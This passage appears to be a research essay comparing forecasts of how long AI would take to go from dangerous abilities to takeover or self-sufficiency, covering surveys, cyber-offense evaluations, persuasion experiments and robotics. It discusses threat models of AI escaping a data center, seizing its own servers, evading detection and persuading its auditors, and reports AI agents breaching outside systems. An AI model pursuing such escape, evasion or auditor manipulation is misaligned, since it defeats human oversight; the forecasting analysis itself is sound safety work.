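The choice of respondents matters about as much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who used nearly the same definition of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half expected such machines by 2030, 17 years before the median in the AI Impacts survey. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. They chose to take part in an AI forecasting exercise, so they were probably more impressed by AI than the average researcher.

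*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of AI Impacts' latest survey round, run in December 2024, and says that advanced AI is coming "sooner than we thought". The median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That forecast already looks far too late, because Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026.

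*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey, conducted more than a decade earlier, that dealt more directly with the step to superintelligence. The experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do most human jobs, by 2040 to 2050. They expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. This interval starts from something closer to weak AGI than to a dangerous hacking system, and 30 years was an upper figure, so the comparison with 28 months on Metaculus is loose. But the survey does show that specialists once thought a much longer transition likely.

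### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel asks the same people new questions about once a month for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were a broad group of 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

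Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Their accuracy there has lasted for years, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but that doesn't guarantee they will be as accurate about AI. Respondents in the panel's first three waves spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. AGI by this definition is less skilled than a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but it has to be on sale and fairly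 cheap. A company could therefore have a dangerous system in its own data centers for some time before that system met the definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because of the 20% chance of no agreement this century, the overall chance reaches 50% later than 2050. For a person with exactly these views, that happens around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

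The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. They expected progress sooner than the experts did on coding as well. On METR's time-horizon test, they expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

Subtracting these dates gives about 20 years from eight-hour software tasks to AGI for the experts and 19 for the superforecasters, so the groups disagree mainly about when the interval starts. Their start dates already look too late. Both groups expected a time horizon of about three and a half hours at the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from that measurement.

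Superforecasters have not always expected faster AI progress than experts. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would soon speed up threefold, fitting the progress of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI could beat human researchers at month-long research projects. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could change either median substantially.

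The conditional answer still bears on the interval, because the superforecasters thought a threefold speedup unlikely even if AI could beat researchers at month-long projects. Such an AI would be well on its way to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Takeoff in the AI Futures Project's models involves speedups many times larger. Someone who accepts the pilot's answers should therefore expect an interval much closer to LEAP's two decades than to those models' two years.

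Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's effect more than experts have. LEAP panelists rate AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

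### Probabilities and guesses about other people

Several LEAP questions will be settled by what the panel itself thinks later. This makes it possible to settle a question about a vague idea such as AGI, but the answers are easy to misread. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists estimated how many of their colleagues would later pick each scenario as the closest match to what happened. The first reports presented these estimates as the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

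The mistake can be large. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would truthfully answer 20% for "rapid" while believing rapid progress has no chance. The three scenarios also left out intermediate and more extreme outcomes, so a person who expected superintelligence by 2030 had to choose "rapid" along with people who expected much less.

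The 2026 question about AGI avoids the worst of this problem because panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree. But a majority could take years to form, so the recorded date may come after the event that matters for safety. Manifold's polls have the same weakness.

### Which intervals can be compared

| Source | Start | End | Length | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
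| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent AI | 28 months | Direct median |
| casens's page, October 2025 | Weak AGI | Superintelligent oracle | 22 months | Direct median |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI | General AI with robotics | 38 months | Difference of medians |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | All tasks | All occupations | 69 years | Difference of medians |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Eight-hour software tasks | AGI on sale | 20 years | Difference of medians |
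| Müller and Bostrom | Most human jobs | Superintelligence | Under 30 years | Direct estimate |

Only the two direct Metaculus medians share a start and a method, though they come from different dates. The 20-year and 28-month figures cover different stretches, so the gap between them need not reflect a stark disagreement about takeoff. Eight-hour software tasks come well before an Automated Coder (AC), and the LEAP figure ends at AGI, when most of the period covered by a takeoff forecast would still remain.

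A common start makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose AI systems already had a dangerous level of hacking ability at the end of 2026. With the start fixed, the median intervals follow directly from the median end dates:

| Forecasters | End of the interval | Median interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's respondents | Machines better at every task, by 2030 | up to 4 years |
| Metaculus | General AI with robotics, November 2030 | nearly 4 years |
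| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task, 2047 | about 20 years |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI on sale, 2047 (if before 2100) | about 20 years |
| LEAP experts | AGI on sale, 2050 (if before 2100) | about 23 years |

People who choose to forecast AI expect AGI in about four years, while people recruited for surveys expect it in twenty or more. Different definitions of AGI can't explain the gap, because LEAP's definition doesn't require robots and should be easier to meet than Metaculus's.

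Track records support the shorter figures, at least for AI abilities. Todd compared forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but still predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, at the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. Heads of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon. What they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

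Metaculus forecasts have not been reliable either. Users once expected weak AGI in January 2026, but it had not arrived by then. The peculiar tests used to define weak AGI may explain the miss, but a forecast that uses those tests to mark the start of the interval has the same problem.

Forecasters were much more accurate about AI's economic effects. Most expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little. Their record is therefore a reason to forecast earlier dates for cognitive abilities, but not for AI running power stations and factories. An interval that ends when AI runs them could still be long.

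The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave of LEAP, in which panelists estimated the chance of a smaller AI disaster and the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The same panelists would be well placed to estimate how many years would separate the capabilities needed for each.

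## Forecasts for cyber offense and persuasion

Few people have forecast when AI systems will acquire particular hacking or persuasion abilities, but researchers had tested systems extensively on both by late 2026. The results bear on both the start and the end of the interval, because an ability that is already dangerous may have started it, and one that still falls well short of what a takeover requires may be the last to arrive.

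An AI could reach three levels of ability: helping a human attacker, matching a professional, and exceeding the best human teams. Helping an attacker who is already skilled can be enough to cause severe harm. An AI that matches a professional is more worrying because thousands of copies can work at once. To defeat governments that are trying to stop it, an AI might have to beat their best teams.

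### Dated forecasts of hacking

The most detailed forecast is by Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. Dean's measure is the hacking horizon. An AI with a five-hour horizon succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five professionals five hours. These are the figures for the best AI at the leading American company:

| Date | Hacking horizon | Research speedup |
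| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 50 minutes | 1.3 |
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 5 |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 25 |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 1,000 |

Dean based the early figures on Cybench, the set of hacking problems used in the scenario. For the later ones, Dean assumed that hacking ability would keep rising with the research speedup, so the horizon doubles about every 24 days during 2027. The hacking forecast therefore depends mostly on the forecast for research automation, and a delay in automation would also delay superhuman hacking.

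Other forecasters expected slower progress. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, 421 people predicted the best Cybench score at the end of 2025. Their median prediction was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing results that made their products look dangerous. Dean's forecast of 80% was much closer, but it allowed the AI ten attempts at each problem. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 82% on a subset of the problems with a single attempt.

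A Metaculus forecast also looks too late. As of July 2025, 14 people had answered *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), which concerns systems outside the AI's designated environment. Their median was July 2028, and the middle half of the forecast ran from January 2027 to May 2030. But by July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. If that breach meets the question's rules, it came two years before the median.

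Some forecasts are too easily met to show when a dangerous capability will arrive. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites one from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which was at least 95% confident that AI would make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) is more specific. It forecasts that from 2026 to 2028 ordinary criminals will get packaged tools, such as phishing kits and adapted versions of known attacks, and that only highly capable groups will get the most out of the best models.

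Forecasts of actual damage are a poor guide to ability, because AI could have the necessary ability for years before anyone used it to do such damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in mid-2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. If the yearly risk is constant, those figures work out at about 4% and 5% a year. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025. That didn't happen, but this is little evidence of what a determined attacker could have done with AI.

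### The levels that AI has reached

AI was giving attackers serious help by November 2025 at the latest, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about 30 targets. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to extracting data. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), published the same month, concluded that AI had mastered tests at the level of a junior professional but could not yet run a full operation alone.

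Within about six months, AI could attack an easy target by itself. The British government's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them.

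Dean's forecast for December 2026 was five hours of work by a team of five, or 25 person-hours. By that rough conversion, AI reached a similar level more than six months early, although an undefended practice network is easier than most real targets. *AI 2027 Tracker* likewise compares Mythos with the scenario's Agent-2, which appears in early 2027.

OpenAI's own ratings moved quickly too. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as having High cyber capability. By September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had given GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. A model earns that rating if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

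- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

The rating is more believable than an advertising claim because it led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening safeguards.

On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security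 team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Even so, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress surprised the institute. The National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same week.

There is less evidence that AI exceeds the best human teams. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.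 The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". GPT-6.2 Astra might also do better than the version Irregular tested.

All these tests are imperfect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they can understate a model's ability when testers fail to draw it out, and outside groups have sometimes got better results than the developers did by giving a model better tools. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford report's finding that AI takes only months to master tests meant to be challenging for years.

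A forecaster who counts expert-level hacking as dangerous should therefore treat the interval as already begun. September 2026 is a defensible start, because the Critical rating describes attacks on systems whose failure could do severe harm. April 2026 is also possible for someone who thinks attacks on many weakly defended organizations would be severe enough. Only a forecaster who requires AI to beat the best human teams can still put the start in the future.

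### The distance to superhuman hacking

Hacking could also be one of the last capabilities to arrive if a takeover requires the highest level of hacking ability. Dean surveyed about ten people at a security workshop on how capable an AI would have to be to seize control of its own servers in a well-protected data center, or to escape from it. Their answers came to a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours for both. Dean forecasts that AI will reach that level around October 2027, ten months after it reaches the five-hour level.

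Extrapolating the measured trend gives a very different date. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of cyber task AI could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Going from 5 hours to 3,000 is a 600-fold increase, or about 9.2 doublings, which would take 43 months at that rate, until the middle of 2030. The institute measures tasks against single experts instead of five-person teams and requires 80% success, but a steady doubling time can still be compared roughly across the two measures.

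The true date could well be earlier than 2030. The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend. Both models did so well on the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, that the institute could no longer measure their limits precisely. But a modestly faster trend would fall far short of Dean's forecast, which requires AI to speed up AI research many times over and the gains to carry over fully to hacking.

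Evading detection may also be harder for AI to learn than breaking in. In separate tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every network attack task and every task involving software flaws, but at only 52% of the evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers who use an AI to steal data may not mind if someone notices a week later. But an AI trying to escape human control has to stay hidden for much longer, so its weakest hacking skill, which may be evasion, could determine when the full combination arrives.

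### Altman's prediction about persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported that Altman also expected "some very strange outcomes". The prediction gives the order of the two capabilities but no date, and it doesn't define superhuman persuasion.

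Dated forecasts of persuasion are rare. In the survey analyzed by Epoch AI, the median forecast was a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its ratings in April of that year, so the forecast can't be checked. This leaves experiments as the main evidence.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) found that AI was most persuasive when it gave people a lot of information. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. It remained unclear whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled, highly motivated people.

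Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinions than a neutral chat about something else:

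| Persuader | Number of people | Change in opinion, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | – | about 13 |

The expert debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the second experiment, they also practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

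The AI systems' advantage came from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to replies of human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

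In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when very little money is at stake.

Altman was right in one sense, because AI beat skilled human persuaders in text conversations before anyone had automated AI research. It is less clear how far ahead persuasion came. Altman said in 2026 that AI had already passed the "singularity", the point at which it surpasses humans, but Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who disputes the evidence for this. If Altman were right about that too, the experiments would have demonstrated superhuman persuasion less than a year earlier, which is too short a gap to count as "well before".

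### Changing opinions and holding power

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

A shift of 1.9 points would be small in an election. If a campaign got an AI to talk with one voter in ten for 15 minutes, the average opinion among all voters would be about 0.2 points higher on a 100-point scale several months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that. Holding people's attention for that long without paying them is also hard. Reaching more people often influences the public more than making each message more persuasive.

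Political control is harder still. To keep it, an AI would have to win over people with opposing interests and hold their support through scandals and bad news. Its rivals could use AI too. If both sides had equally persuasive systems, their efforts might largely cancel out, and the companies that decide what their models will argue for could gain the most influence.

But an AI takeover might not require persuading the public. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could try to influence the people who audit it. Auditors are a much smaller audience, and the AI might talk with them every day, but they would also know more than the average participant and have more reason to be suspicious. An experiment in which strangers discuss policy provides little evidence about which of these differences would matter more.

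Persuasion therefore seems unlikely to start the interval by itself, although scammers could already use it to do harm, and an attacker could use it to get passwords that are difficult to steal. Whether it could end the interval depends on how persuasive AI would need to be. AI can already beat experts in short text conversations. Nobody has shown that it can win lasting control over officials or institutions, and no forecast gives a date for this.

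### Why the two abilities may diverge

Hacking gives an AI clear feedback, because an attack either gets into a system or fails, and a program can check the result. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, reset the machines and train the AI on whatever worked. A successful attack on the hardest range costs $50, so a developer can afford a large number of attempts.

Feedback on persuasion comes from people, who can react differently from one another to the same argument and might react differently themselves tomorrow. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders to measure its average effect. At 14 minutes each, that is more than 230 hours of participants' time. Researchers then have to wait months to learn whether the effect lasts. An AI trained only on people's immediate reactions might become good at producing opinions that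 soon fade.

Data on how conversations changed people's opinions is also hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues shared only 24 of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their effects to train persuasive AI. Chatbot companies have far more conversations, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but they rarely know what a user believed before a conversation, let alone ten months after it.

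People can also resist in ways that software can't. They can stop reading, ask a friend or decide never to trust a particular source again. So far, though, labeling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

The opposing argument is that better general reasoning improves both abilities. The AI systems in the experiments were general-purpose models, and they needed only a prompt telling them to provide information to beat champion debaters. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best persuader, and its coding impressed Kokotajlo enough that he moved his forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) earlier. Hacking is also improving at nearly the same rate as general software engineering. The AI Security Institute used METR's results to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, compared with its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

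This is a good reason to expect both abilities to improve, but not necessarily at the same rate. Better reasoning can produce better arguments, but the time people are willing to spend on them stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between their first three experiments, even though the third took place about five months apart from the other two. Five months is too short to establish a plateau, but it is longer than one doubling time for hacking.

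If hacking advances faster than persuasion, the interval gets longer. It starts earlier because AI can attack computer systems sooner, and it may end later if a takeover requires lasting political influence. If general reasoning quickly improves both skills, persuasion will add little to the interval after AI reaches expert level in other fields.

### Starting the interval at hacking

Most models of takeoff start at AC or a similar milestone. Moving the start to the cyber threshold adds the time between that threshold and AC. The threshold's date is already fixed, so subtracting it from a median is safe. This table uses the AC forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026:

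| Forecaster | Median date for AC | Added time, from April 2026 | Added time, from September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | 19 months | 14 months |
| Halstead | January 2029 | 33 months | 28 months |
| Lifland | January 2030 | 45 months | 40 months |

For Lifland, the added time is longer than the two years between AC and superintelligence in the median forecast from December 2025. A forecast that starts at AC would therefore leave out more than half of the period when AI is dangerous but can't yet do everything a takeover requires.

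The November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a much shorter added time. If a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, AC must come within 16 months of September 2026. Their forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) implies a 35–65% chance that it arrives less than 16 months after Astra's Critical rating. Three of those months had passed by early December.

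## Robotics and the time until AI can do without people

Forecasters who give each capability its own date usually put robotics last. If hacking is the first dangerous capability and AI already has it, and if a catastrophe requires machines that can do people's physical work, then the length of the interval depends largely on robotics.

### Why robots come last

One reason is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody has kept a similar record of what hands feel or how hard they press. In Cotra and Lee's debate about self-sufficiency, the moderator raised roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the sensors for collecting such data barely exist. Developers instead record people steering robots by remote control, as Binder describes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).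 Robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but each hour of recordings takes about an hour of someone's time.

A useful robot also has to keep working, and its reliability may matter more than its speed. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That robot saves about $5,000 a week. A robot half as fast as a person would save $2,500 a week and pay for itself in 12 weeks if it never broke down. But Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. If the slower robot broke down that often and each repair cost more than $2,500, it would never pay for itself, however cheap it was to buy.

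Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if all of them went to humanoids. Robots with dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

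People disagree about whether robots are limited mainly by their software or their hardware. Binder and Cotra think the main limit is software. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks, so crude hands can do skilled work when a capable mind controls them. Lee thinks today's robots also fall short in touch, balance and durability, and raises the cost of keeping millions of them in repair. Better AI could fix software limits by updating existing robots, while hardware limits would require new designs and years of testing. The examples of remote control support Binder and Cotra on what a robot could do, but they don't address Lee's point about repair costs.

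### Robots in late 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very fast. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, and that theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth.

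Few of these robots do much useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the manufacturer UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

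Larger orders depend on robots improving. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Humanoid robots are a tiny part of robotics. In 2025 China made 12,800 of them, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, most of which stand in one place and do one job. Those industrial robots already do a lot of factory work, but people still have to bring them parts and repair them.

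### Forecasts of one capable robot, and of millions

Years could separate three different milestones: a robot that can do varied manual work, large numbers of such robots, and AI that can sustain itself without people.

The forecast with the earliest date comes from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that Erdil expects AI to control robots for simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by the end of 2027. Robots can already fold laundry, so this is mostly a forecast about speed. The early date is still striking because Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

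Forecasts of more general robots cluster around 2030:

- In July 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The figure had been 45% the previous October. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so the uncertain part is the learning.
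- In late 2025, traders in a Manifold market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, gave a 53% chance of a robot that does household chores very reliably before 2030.
- In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with slower AI progress than *AI 2027*, household robots reach the reliability and adoption of Waymo's 2025 driverless taxis between 2028 and 2030.

These robots would be useful, but a machine that can tidy a kitchen may be a long way from one that can repair a chip factory.

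Forecasts for large numbers of robots differ more. TechNode (2026) reports a projection of 60,000 humanoids shipped in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which means shipments would double about every 16 months, compared with about every six months recently. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Omdia that annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s. It also reports that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese companies to sell about 28,000 in all of 2026. Those companies had almost certainly passed that by September, since they make nearly all of the world's humanoids.

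If annual shipments grew at a steady rate from 60,000 to 500,000, companies would ship about 1.1 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030. Yet in October 2025, the 23 people answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of about 3.5 million before 2031 for housework alone. Traders in RemNi's small Manifold market, *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?*, were more cautious, giving a 76% chance that companies would make a million humanoids of any kind before 2033. Because few people answered either question, the analysis of factories and parts is probably a better guide.

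Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly humanoid robot production could grow if very capable robots created almost unlimited demand at the end of 2027. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots.

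### Cotra's path to self-sufficiency

Forecasters disagree most about when AI will become self-sufficient. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this might happen within five years and would more likely than not happen within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does.

Cotra's later essay in Planned Obsolescence applies three thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to two industries, AI research and AI production. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, the machines that make chips, and power plants. Self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in production, the point at which AI can just barely keep the whole supply chain running and growing without people.

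Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. These AI systems could probably learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from far less data than current systems need. The data shortage that holds back robotics would then mostly disappear. The remaining work would be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

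Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, compares two people's medians:

| Forecaster | Parity in AI research | Parity in AI production | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | early 2030 | mid-2032 | about 2½ years |
| Greenblatt | early 2031 | late 2034 | nearly 4 years |

Greenblatt's later milestone is harder than Cotra's because it also requires AI to contribute more than people do to winning wars. Self-sufficiency should come before either date in the production column, since AI reaches adequacy before parity. Greenblatt also warns that differences like these overstate the typical wait. His median dates for research parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a median wait of about 1.75 years between them if research parity arrives before 2035.

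One of Lee's two main objections to dates this early is that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that chips are scarce enough that training AI on those workers' jobs would be profitable, and that smarter AI systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

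Lee also objects that the last 1% of each job may need a person, and that this remaining work is scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs occasional human help, someone has to be there to provide it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

Lee is cautious because self-driving cars and delivery robots took far longer to spread than their early demonstrations suggested. That is good evidence against AI becoming self-sufficient in the next few years, but weaker evidence that it will take 50 years. Human engineers developed those machines, whereas AI that surpassed the best engineers could work on later robots.

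When AI becomes self-sufficient also depends on whether companies put it in charge of physical work. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Even so, there may be a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the few remaining people are essential. AI might also skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently smart AI might do this, but thinks it could take decades.

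### How fast robots could build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe how AI could make physical production grow explosively in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. This could multiply physical output by ten within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
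3. AI develops nanotechnology. Machines too small to see might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The last stage is by far the most speculative. The first stage matters for the interval because it needs only people willing to follow instructions, not advanced robots.

Binder reaches a similar figure for robot factories by another method. US government tables for 2017 record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers and reinvested nearly all its output. The economy would double in size about once a year, or in "well under two years" allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

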